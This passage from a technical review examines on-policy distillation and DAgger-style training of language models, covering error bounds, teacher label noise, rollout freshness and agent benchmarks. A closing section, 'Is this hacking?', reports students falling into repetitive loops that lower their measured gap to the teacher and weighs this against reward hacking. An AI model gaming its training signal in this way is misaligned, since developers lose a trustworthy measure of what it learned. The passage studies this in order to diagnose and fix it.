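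Theory and practice are also hard to reconcile when teacher and student share an architecture, since the student can then represent the teacher. Sriraman and colleagues say that on-policy distillation still works better in this case, and suggest that noise explains why. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on the teachers' texts recovered their skills about as well as on-policy distillation did, which is closer to what we would expect from Foster and colleagues' guarantee.

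### When the student cannot copy its expert

A small student usually cannot reproduce a large teacher exactly, a problem theorists call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) defines the resulting error as one that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove. The student can still do worse than this minimum, and how much worse again depends on length.

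In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct cases in which next-token prediction, even with unlimited data, selects a model whose squared distance from the expert is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the text's length. In other cases it fails completely. The log loss has no upper limit, so a model that is right on almost every text can score worse than a mediocre one if it gives a single expert token a probability near zero.

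A method that compares candidate models on whole texts avoids this growth, but it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely for a simple family of text models. Interaction does not automatically help, because the barrier also applies to Forward, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step on the states its earlier policies reach. In the proof, the best available model differs from the expert by an exponentially small amount, so the result is little evidence of how often the barrier matters in practice.

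Whether interaction is necessary also depends on which states the expert visits. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish three regimes:

- Easy: the learner can represent the expert, and cloning works given enough data.
- Hard: the learner cannot represent the expert and reaches states the expert never visits. Only fresh labels from the expert prevent a loss on the order of T²e.
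- "Goldilocks": the learner cannot represent the expert, but no state is more than K times as common in its runs as in the expert's. Cloning then loses at most KuTe or T²e, whichever is smaller.

When K is 10, the bound in the running example is 2, compared with 0.2 for DAgger and 10 for cloning. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can close the gap with DAgger without new labels, because it can be used to work out which existing demonstrations to weight more heavily.

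A language model provides its own simulator, since it can generate as much text as anyone wants. But K is enormous if each prefix counts as a separate state, which would put text in the hard regime. For example, if a model gives every token in a 100-token passage a probability 10% higher than a person would, it is almost 14,000 times as likely as a person to write that passage. This measure is too pessimistic, because a network generalizes between similar prefixes. People do write wrong products and correct them, even if nobody has written the exact text that leads up to "7 × 12 = 74".

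Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, suggest a different use for interaction. Their learner only has to represent how much reward each action leads to under the expert, which can be far simpler than representing the expert's choices. For example, an expert may choose among many equally good actions, and a learner that only needs to earn reward can ignore how the expert picks among them. Viano and colleagues prove that this approach works with interaction and can fail without it.

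In four control tasks, the expert was a network 64 units wide and the learners ranged from 64 units down to two. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width but got worse as the learner shrank. The new method held up best. In a separate test, it quickly matched the expert's reward, but its behavior did not move any closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger's did. A weak learner may therefore benefit most from interaction when it is not trained to resemble the expert.

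### Which assumptions does text meet?

A model that writes "7 × 12 = 74" can correct the slip in one sentence, so u is close to zero if only the final answer counts. But an agent that has emailed the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file cannot repair the damage by writing more. Because the bound uses the worst slip in any state the learner reaches, a single irreversible action can make u as large as the total reward.

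*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a teacher recovers from a student's mistakes in mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher continued a smaller student's solutions from several points, 16 times from each. When the student's solution was wrong but the teacher could usually solve the problem alone, the teacher's success rate fell from 82% at the start to 29% near the end. On correct solutions it never fell below 93%, so length alone did not cause the drop. The 53-point drop comes from many steps, whereas u describes the effect of one. If a single mistake caused the whole drop, u would be 0.53, and DAgger's bound would be about half of cloning's.

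Some mistakes are also easier to recover from than others. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) compared letting a teacher continue after an error with going back to a point before it, using equal compute for both. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the better choice depended on the error. Some mistakes leave too little compute for a repair, and for those it is more useful to learn to avoid the step.

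Practical methods also depart from the conditions of DAgger's proof. On-policy distillation discards old data, which is a smaller obstacle because Ross and colleagues' argument works with any "no-regret" method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. A larger obstacle is that no-regret guarantees usually need a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The proof also assumes one expert. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that with several teachers, reverse KL can favor a wrong opening in long texts, because it rewards openings after which the teachers agree on the rest of the text. If the teachers agree after a wrong start but word the rest of a right answer differently, the right answer's penalty for disagreement multiplies with each token.

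*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by having a teacher correct only the student's earliest error and then letting the student continue. It derives a loss of at most Te for this method, against roughly T²e/2 for cloning. But the proof for this method assumes a low error rate on the student's own states, while the cloning bound assumes this only on the teacher's states. If each mistake adds one to the loss, a low error rate on the student's own states gives the Te bound however the student was trained. The proof doesn't establish that correcting the first error produces that low rate, which has to be tested experimentally.

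Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) state in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* that their method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee. A student model begins a programming task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. After the switch, the expert's own actions affect which states follow, so the data is only partly on-policy. But because the expert finishes each run, software tests can check the result, and the developers can discard the runs that fail. Under DAgger, the student finishes the run itself, so a test at the end would not show whether any particular expert label was good.

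## Do models trained on corrected student text perform better?

In most published comparisons, students that learn from a teacher's labels on their own text score higher than students that learn only from the teacher's text. Learning from these labels also often takes far less computing than reinforcement learning. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from using the student's text, because many experiments change several things at once.

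The students are small models, with 77 million to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but are not state of the art. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, on-policy distillation brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 74% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The report lists 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time.

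### Results on single answers

In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5, an older family of language models. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. The tasks were summarizing news articles, translating English into German and solving grade-school math problems. Every method started from the same fine-tuned student.

Averaged across student sizes, training on the student's own text improved summaries 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did. The ratio was 1.7 for translation and 1.9 for math. The gains themselves were modest. In translation, for example, the smallest student started at 25.6 BLEU and the teacher scored only 28. More strikingly, on-policy distillation with 5% of the news articles, and none of the human-written summaries, beat both ordinary distillation and ImitKD with the full dataset. Because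 GKD's setting λ changes only whose text the student trains on, these experiments isolate the effect of that choice better than most later ones.

The result that inspired Thinking Machines comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Qwen's developers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on texts from larger Qwen3 models. They then trained separate copies of it on math and programming problems, one with reinforcement learning and one with on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model.

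| Training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's texts only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on all six benchmarks in the comparison and used a tenth of the computing time. That figure leaves out the time spent training the teachers, Qwen's large models, which had themselves gone through reinforcement learning.

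The developers also measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged, at 90.0% for AIME 2024 and 83.3% for AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. The developers take this as a sign that a teacher's probabilities let a student find solutions it could not reach before. Their evidence is only one more solved problem in each year's set of 30.

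The experiment shows that a student learns more from a score for every token than from one grade per answer. It does not show that scoring the student's text works better than scoring the teacher's text, because neither version of the student went on to train on more of the teacher's texts.

Thinking Machines tried to fill this gap. It fine-tuned the base version of the same 8-billion-parameter model on solutions to 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. Thinking Machines estimated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute than further fine-tuning, or 30 times less if the compute for generating the teacher's fine-tuning solutions is included. The estimate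 extrapolates from the first 400,000 prompts, and Thinking Machines acknowledges that the trend might not have held.

A second experiment compares distillation with reinforcement learning more directly. Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning on math problems, then used the result as the teacher for a student, a fresh copy of the base model. The student caught up with the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning had needed. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a strategy that works, and distillation skips that search because the student copies the teacher's strategy. The student came close to the teacher even when it trained on 5,120 rollouts for a single calculus problem. It can't have learned much mathematics from one problem, so it probably picked up a general way of working.

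*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) also found that a variant of the method outperformed reinforcement learning. The variant raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, by which point GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, had reached about 25%. Ordinary on-policy distillation did less well in a test on logic puzzles. The student improved at first, collapsed midway through training and then recovered, but stayed below its teacher.

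### How fresh must the student's text be?

DAgger collects new states in every round because the learner keeps changing. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) tests whether distillation needs to do the same. In semi-on-policy distillation, the student writes one rollout per problem before training begins, and the teacher scores these rollouts once. The student then trains on the same rollouts throughout. The program still recomputes the student's probabilities at every step, so the difference between teacher and student stays up to date.

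They compared the two methods on 17 teacher–student pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Within each pair, both methods used the same math problems in the same order, the same sampled-token score and the same maximum rollout length. They measured average accuracy on four recent mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem.

Fixed rollouts did better in 14 of the 17 pairs, both on average over training and at the last step, although the 14 pairs are not quite the same for the two measures. Their biggest lead at the last step was 13.1 points, for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. Where fresh rollouts finished ahead, they led by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

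The advantage of fixed rollouts shrank as the initial overlap between teacher and student rose, with a correlation of −0.73. To measure overlap, Zhao and colleagues listed the 64 most probable next tokens for each model at every position in the student's first rollouts, and took the share of tokens on both lists. Their 17 pairs fall into two groups:

| Initial overlap | Number of pairs | Average lead of fixed rollouts during training |
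|---|---|---|
| 57% to 64% | 9 | 1.5 to 7.6 points |
| 69% to 89% | 8 | −1.4 to 1.4 points |

Most of the correlation comes from the difference between these groups. Within the low-overlap group, overlap barely predicts the size of the lead. The pair with the least overlap, 57%, had a lead of 3.3 points, less than half that of a pair with 59%. The groups also differ in their teachers. In all nine low-overlap pairs, a Qwen3 student learned from a specialized Instruct or Thinking version of a Qwen3 model, while most of the high-overlap teachers were made by further reinforcement learning on a model from the student's own family. Some other difference between these kinds of teachers may therefore explain the correlation.

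Fixed rollouts also reduce computation, because the student doesn't generate new text during training and the teacher doesn't have to score it. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took 63 GPU hours instead of 480. The largest speedup that Zhao and colleagues report, 11.4 times, is partly due to a shorter limit on the fixed rollouts. With the same limit for both methods, it was 2.3 times.

### Why fresh text can hurt

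Old rollouts from the student work well, but when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with fixed rollouts from the teacher and left everything else the same, the results were worse in both pairs they tested. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text before distillation also lowered the student's final accuracy, even though it slightly raised the overlap.

These results support DAgger's reasoning that a student benefits from labels on the kind of text it writes itself, but the text does not always have to come from the student's latest version. DAgger lies between the two methods in the experiment because it keeps old states as it adds new ones.

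Fresh rollouts seem to do harm when they become unlike anything the teacher would write. In 15 of the 16 pairs for which Zhao and colleagues tracked length, the on-policy student's rollouts became 7% to 113% longer than its first ones, and in some pairs they became longer than the teacher's. In the pairs they examined most closely, the rollouts also came to contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "actually". On a problem about the hundreds digit of a sum, a 1.7-billion-parameter student found the right digit, 2, in 5,688 tokens before training. After 201 steps of on-policy distillation, it worked out the same digit, then questioned that result, gave reasons for 3 instead, and was still going back and forth when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

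Each time, the teacher might well have written "wait" too, given the same prefix. A student that learns to write "wait" more often then produces more prefixes that express doubt, where another "wait" is likely. Fixed rollouts prevent this feedback loop because the student's new habits don't affect the training text.

Cutting rollouts short is not a full solution. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on the first quarter of each fixed rollout, using more rollouts to keep the number of tokens the same, the student learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The student apparently learns things from the later stages of a solution that it does not learn from the opening.

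Fresh rollouts worked better than fixed ones for a base model (one without instruction tuning), because its first rollouts were too poor to learn from. In a pair with 87% overlap, a student also improved further after switching from fixed to fresh rollouts. In low-overlap pairs, students that made the same switch moved towards the accuracy of on-policy distillation alone, even when that meant getting worse. All of the training problems were mathematical, so it is unclear how far this pattern extends to other kinds of text.

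The teacher's labels are also more useful on some rollouts than on others. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, took rollouts from two small Qwen3 students and had the students continue many times from chosen tokens. They used the share of continuations that ended in a right answer to determine which tokens led to success, and therefore the direction an ideal update would take. They then compared this direction with that of the distillation update, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

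For the 1.7-billion-parameter student on yes-or-no reading questions, the average alignment was 0.058 on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on those that ended in a right one. The other settings were similar, though for the same student on multiple-choice exam questions the simple average did not differ reliably between the two groups. A teacher therefore helps most where the student is failing, as the case for correction predicts. But the alignment is weak even on failed rollouts, partly because many of the teacher's preferences concern style, such as "four" instead of "4".

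### Handing an agent's task to an expert

For software agents, the usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent has to find the fault and change the code, and the project's tests check whether the change works.

In Lauffer and colleagues' on-policy expert corrections, the expert takes over the student's task at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert gets the full history but isn't told that another model produced it. In runs that pass the tests, the expert's turns serve as labels and the student's turns as context. In one run, the student looked for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, and then the expert found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

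The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from 2,000 demonstrations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert.

| Further training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

A model trained on about the same amount of data solved 20 more problems out of 500 when corrections replaced a third of the demonstrations. Early experiments suggested that mixing demonstrations and corrections works better than using either alone. This makes sense because corrections after a handover never show how the expert would begin a task.

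The student's own turns make poor labels. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained on them, the result fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all of the gain. A run that passes the tests may have succeeded despite a poor first half, so passing doesn't show that the student's turns were good. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student, including those turns made no difference. In a related result on single answers, Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning a model on its own samples, with no teacher involved, made it worse at following instructions.

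Expert turns could also be poor in runs that passed the tests. In some of these runs, the agent read files over and over or repeated the same action. Without a filter for such runs, the 32-billion-parameter student reached only 36.4%, about the same as with demonstrations alone.

The timing of the handover may also matter. Lauffer and colleagues trained on three equal sets of corrections, mixed with demonstrations, that differed in when the expert took over. The score was 31.0% with handovers in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6% with handovers in turns 16 to 30. DAgger's reasoning would predict this, because later handovers contain more of the student's own history, but the difference is only eight problems.

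### DAgger with mixed turns

Li and colleagues follow the original procedure more closely. The student and teacher each take some of the turns in a task, and the teacher labels every turn. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. They tested the models on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that would run on their system.

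| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (18 problems) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (17 problems) for the larger one. On a separate set of 100 problems, DAgger led by one problem for the smaller student and three for the larger. The reinforcement learning result is not a fair comparison, because that method trained on 293 tasks while the others had 2,338 available.

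The largest gains in the table come from the student learning to submit a change to the code. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student submitted one in only 52% of its runs, and after any of the three main methods it did so in about 98%. Of the changes it submitted, 21% were correct before training, 23% after fine-tuning, 24% after on-policy distillation and 28% after DAgger. The untrained student may have submitted mainly on easier problems, so comparing these shares probably understates how much the methods taught it. Even so, fine-tuning and on-policy distillation seem to have taught this student mostly to submit a change, while DAgger also made its changes more accurate.

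Li and colleagues attribute DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation to the turns the teacher takes. An untrained student soon gets stuck when it works alone, so its early rollouts contain few situations worth learning from. The timing of the gains fits this account. After about 3,000 training samples, DAgger had reached 20% on a 100-problem subset of SWE-bench, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation.

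But the two methods also use different labels, and a weak student may rarely write the words that on-policy distillation would reward. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of mixing turns. Among runs in which the agent submitted nothing, 44% ended in repetitive loops after on-policy distillation, compared with 23% after DAgger, but this analysis of failures adds little because the 44% represents only about seven runs.

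The results for agents do agree with those of Zhao and colleagues on one point. In both cases, the best training text included the student's way of working but stayed close enough to the teacher's for the labels to be useful. Text purely from the teacher or purely from the current student was less effective.

### Correcting only the first error

SCoRe, a method from Lyu and colleagues, leaves more of the work to the student. The student first learns the basics from demonstrations on a fifth of the tasks, then attempts the rest by itself. The teacher reads each finished attempt and fixes the earliest mistake, and the student continues from there. The teacher can step in up to five times per task, though most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. The final text, mostly written by the student, becomes training data if it leads to the right answer.

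Unlike on-policy expert corrections, SCoRe uses the student's steps as labels. This is less risky than usual because the teacher has checked those steps for errors and the student then solved the task. The teacher also has more information than a DAgger expert, which labels a state without seeing what the learner did next.

With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 72-billion-parameter teacher, the average scores on eight math and fact-finding benchmarks were as follows.

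| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's demonstrations | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected attempts | 46.1 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.2 |
| Corrected attempts, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 |
| The teacher itself | 51.1 |

Students trained on corrected attempts scored about three points higher than students trained on demonstrations, with the same total number of training tasks, but the gain was uneven. On AIME 2025, the student scored 23.3% after its first few demonstrations and dropped to 18.7% after fine-tuning on corrected attempts. This was still better than the 14.7% it scored after cloning the full set of demonstrations.

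The student overtook its teacher only after reinforcement learning that started just before an error instead of at the beginning of the task. The student earned a full reward for solving the task and a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction. When Lyu and colleagues started from the beginning, the average score fell from 52.3 to 48.4. The corrections therefore served both as examples to copy and as a guide to where the student needed practice. SCoRe with reinforcement learning also beat on-policy distillation in their web-search tests, though we can't tell from that comparison how much of the lead came from the corrections.

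### Use in released models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes on-policy distillation as the last stage of training for six smaller models, with the two largest Qwen3 models as teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview based on developers' own reports, finds that another use has become common among leading developers, who train a separate expert for each field, such as math or programming, and then distill them all into one model. DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were trained this way, and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers.

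The teacher is usually a version of the student model and the same size. GLM-5's developers use an earlier version of the model as the teacher to restore skills that later training had weakened. Thinking Machines tested the same idea on a Qwen3 model that had been trained on company documents. Its score for following instructions had dropped from 85% to 79%, and distillation from the original model raised it to 83%. For Cursor's programming model, Composer 2.5, the teacher is the student itself with a hint added to its input.

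Teachers like these overlap heavily with their students, and fresh rollouts do comparatively well when overlap is high. One of the 17 pairs tested by Zhao and colleagues came from a real pipeline of this kind, for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2. The overlap was 89%. Both methods raised the student from 67.1% to 74.1%, just short of the teacher's 74.4%, but fresh rollouts took 301 GPU hours and fixed ones took 66.

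### Accuracy and human behavior

These benchmarks measure only whether the model's answers are correct and its code works. A student that faithfully imitated an average competitor would make the same mistakes and get the same score. Training that raised its score well above the competitor's would make it more accurate but less like that person.

Two solutions can also get the same grade but differ greatly in length and wording. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter student solved an equation in 2,228 tokens before training, using ten words such as "wait" and "but". After 128 steps of on-policy distillation, it used 9,016 tokens and 117 such words to solve the same equation. It gave the correct answer, 13, both times.

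Other models produced the labels in all of these experiments. Li and colleagues measured how closely their students' choices matched those of the teacher model, which served as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that people, rather than a model, could take over from the student, as they do when they override an agent's actions. Even then, a higher score would show only that the students had learned to solve more problems. To find out whether the students' choices had become more like people's, researchers would have to compare them with the choices of people working on the same tasks.

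## Can a teacher correct text it would never have written?

DAgger works only if the expert gives good advice in every state the learner reaches. The planner in the Super Mario Bros. experiment could do this because it worked out the best move from Mario's current position, regardless of how he had got there. A language model instead predicts what is likely to come next, and, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a text with errors is likely to contain more. A teacher may therefore continue a bad prefix badly even when it could solve the problem from the start.

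On-policy distillation lets the student train on its own prefixes, but the teacher then has to label prefixes that it would not write.

### How well teachers continue a student's text

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had teachers finish solutions that a student had begun. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher solved 61% of the problems in five sets of competition mathematics when it worked alone, but 29% when it had to continue from halfway through a student's solution. The score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher fell less, from 47% to 37%.

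A teacher's score can fall even when its advice is good. A chess master who takes over a lost position can play the best moves available and still lose, and DAgger needs only those moves. But a math solution is rarely lost in this way, because the writer can always start again. Zhang and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the right answer from a student's prefix, and compared the original and trained versions on identical prefixes.

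| Share of the student's solution in the prefix | Original teacher | Retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The retrained teacher was worse than the original at solving problems from scratch, but it solved more than twice as many from the longest prefixes. A model of the teacher's size could therefore recover from many states in which the original teacher failed.

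Part of the original drop might come from the length of the prefix. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. As the student's prefix grew, the teacher gave less probability to its top choice for the next token, though it stayed much more confident on prefixes it had written itself. In training, students' performance improved as the rollout limit rose from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, leveled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000.

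A prefix can also help the model that continues it. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had a student and a teacher continue each other's solutions. As the prefixes got longer, the teacher did worse when continuing the student's text, and the student did better when continuing the teacher's. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the earlier finding that teachers do worse mainly when the solutions they continue are going wrong.

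### Labels that contradict the right answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, examined the labels directly. For each of 500 math questions, they took one right and one wrong solution by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. They looked at the teacher's scores for the tokens of the final answer, which a program can check. They call a label noisy if it has the wrong sign, meaning that it lowers the probability of a right answer or raises the probability of a wrong one.

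The share of noisy labels was 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter one and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. The largest teacher's figure reflects a bias toward negative scores rather than more erratic scoring. It gave negative scores to about 97% of the final answers, whether they were right or wrong. Half of the answers were right, so scoring every answer negatively would make exactly 50% of the labels noisy.

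A strong teacher can give a right answer a negative score because the score compares its probability with the student's. If the student gives the answer a probability of 0.9999 and the teacher gives it 0.999, the score is about −0.001. This counts as noise, even though both models are almost certain of the right answer and the score barely changes the student. A wrong answer can also get a positive score because it follows correctly from an earlier mistake, as "65" did in the pencil problem. The noise rate shows that scores on final answers are a poor guide to correctness, but it is weak evidence about the scores on the reasoning before them.

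Ding and Zhang also trained one student only on rollouts with noisy answer labels and another only on rollouts without them. Both reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as a student trained on all the rollouts, in about the same number of steps. However, a rollout contains thousands of tokens and only a few belong to the final answer, so the two groups may have differed very little in the labels that mattered.

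Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared whole solutions instead. For each solution, they summed the gap between student and teacher over every token, which gives the loss that distillation is designed to reduce. They counted how often a student's wrong solution had a lower loss than its right solution to the same question.

| Models | Math | SuperGPQA (hard questions in many subjects) |
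|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 22% to 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 35% to 39% | 60% to 66% |

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one barely helped, lowering the share by one or two points in math and raising it by six on SuperGPQA.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that teachers often prefer wrong solutions, but the total loss they measure is not quite the teacher's preference. It grows with length, so a short wrong solution can have a lower loss than a long right one. It also depends on the student. Even if the teacher finds the right solution more likely than the wrong one, the right one can have the higher loss if the student favors it even more strongly. The safer conclusion is that close agreement with a teacher is weak evidence that a solution is correct.

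### A fixed penalty in place of the teacher

Ding and Zhang investigated why students improve despite these labels. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, more than half of all tokens had scores within 0.0001 of zero, and the student had been nearly certain of most of these tokens. Training only on the tokens the student found most likely did not improve the student, and replacing their scores with random numbers made no difference. Training only on the 20% of tokens the student found least likely worked as well as training on all of them.

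They then removed the teacher and gave each of those unlikely tokens a score of −0.5. The student improved steadily and roughly matched one trained by standard on-policy distillation. When the score was +0.2 instead, the student's answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps, and after that it produced mostly garbled text.

A negative score can help without a teacher because the probability removed from one token goes mostly to tokens the student already favored. In a text of several thousand tokens, random sampling will sometimes pick a very unlikely token, and one such token can derail a solution. Ding and Zhang got even better results by making the penalty larger where the student was less certain. This raised the student from 13.4% to 48.9% on AIME 2024, while distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 32.1%.

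Much of that gain seems to come from longer reasoning. The student's answers grew from about 4,500 tokens to 23,000 and contained more words such as "wait". When Ding and Zhang excluded positions where such a word was among the student's top five candidates, most of the gain disappeared. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which Ding and Zhang had switched off. With it switched on, the untrained student scored 46.6%, so the penalty appears to have brought out an ability the model already had.

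So a rise in accuracy after distillation is not evidence that the student has become more like its teacher. The experiment also doesn't show that students never imitate, because two students can reach the same score while choosing different words. Other results indicate that the content of the labels matters. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the original Qwen3 teacher with the retrained one and kept the distillation method the same, the student's average score rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. A fixed penalty would be the same for both teachers, so it could not produce this difference.

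The penalty also does little for a student that lacks the relevant knowledge, since it only moves probability among tokens to which the student already gives appreciable probability. Ding and Zhang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, although a 4-billion-parameter model also improved from 25.7% to 37.6% on programming problems. They expect smaller gains for models whose probabilities are already highly concentrated. Their evidence is strongest for small models that can already reason at length but don't do so by default, and much weaker for distillation that combines the skills of several specialized teachers.

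### Agreement on repetitive text

Repetitive loops are the clearest case of a bad prefix leading to bad labels. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. On a fixed set of problems, the share of rollouts with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One text repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The student's average score on nine benchmarks stayed at 6.9%, while its average answer grew from about 13,500 to 22,400 tokens.

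Yu and colleagues took the repeated phrases from these rollouts and built prefixes with different numbers of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL between student and teacher 63-fold and made the teacher more certain of its next token. In a second test, they cut off each looping text 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. They counted the loop as continued if at least 80% of the teacher's eight-token sequences had already appeared near the end of the prefix, which happened in 93% of cases. The teacher always wrote its most probable token, which favors repetition, so it might leave the loop more often if it sampled. But the low KL shows that its full distribution also favored the loop.

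For a model that predicts text, ten repetitions are strong evidence that an eleventh will follow, even though a person would see the tenth as a fault.

Loops also distort the measures that developers use to follow training. Suppose a student writes 500 tokens of ordinary reasoning with an average KL of 0.2 per token, and then 10,000 tokens of a loop with a KL of 0.0004 each. The loop raises the total KL from 100 to 104, but the average per token falls from 0.2 to about 0.01. The student looks about twenty times closer to its teacher, though its reasoning hasn't changed. If the training loss is also an average over the rollout, each useful token now has 1/21 of its former weight.

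Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) describes runs with different models in which training was stable at first, and then repetition rose sharply and stayed high.

### Is this hacking?

Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" in on-policy distillation, meaning that a low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behavior, as scored by the teacher. The repetition loops Yu and colleagues describe don't strictly contradict this, because the teacher does assign each repeated token a high probability given the prefix. But the loops show that text the teacher scores as likely after a bad prefix can be worthless.

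Yu and colleagues call the problem "student-induced teacher hacking" because the student lowers the measured gap by writing text on which the teacher agrees with it. In reinforcement learning, reward hacking usually means that training strengthens a behavior because the behavior earns a reward the designers did not intend. Loops would be hacking in this sense only if the tokens that lead into a loop got credit for the agreement that follows.

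The full reverse KL over whole texts credits each token for its effect on later tokens, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in their derivation. The usual version ignores these effects because it uses a discount factor of zero. If the teacher assigns a low probability to the first token of a loop, that token gets a penalty regardless of what comes later. Inside the loop the scores are close to zero, so training barely encourages or discourages repetition.

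*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way loops become more common. A base model may end its texts with a different special token from the one its teacher uses. In one batch, the student's ending token had a score of −22.5. Such a low score makes the student much less likely to stop, but it does not teach the student to use the teacher's ending token, which the student almost never samples. The student then writes past the natural end of its answer, where the teacher's labels are unreliable. Because all positions share the model's weights, the student's ending token also affected the updates at other positions, and it did so more than any other token. The repeated phrase "I hope it is correct" fits this explanation, since a solution often ends with a line like that.

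"Drift" is therefore a better word than "hacking" for loops under the usual method. "Hacking" fits the repeated phrases that MiniLLM's students wrote, because MiniLLM does credit tokens for later agreement with the teacher. The distinction affects the remedy. If training rewards loops, blocking one kind still leaves a reward for any other text with the same effect. If training only fails to correct them, fixing the ending token or stopping the rollout earlier may be enough.

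### Shorter rollouts

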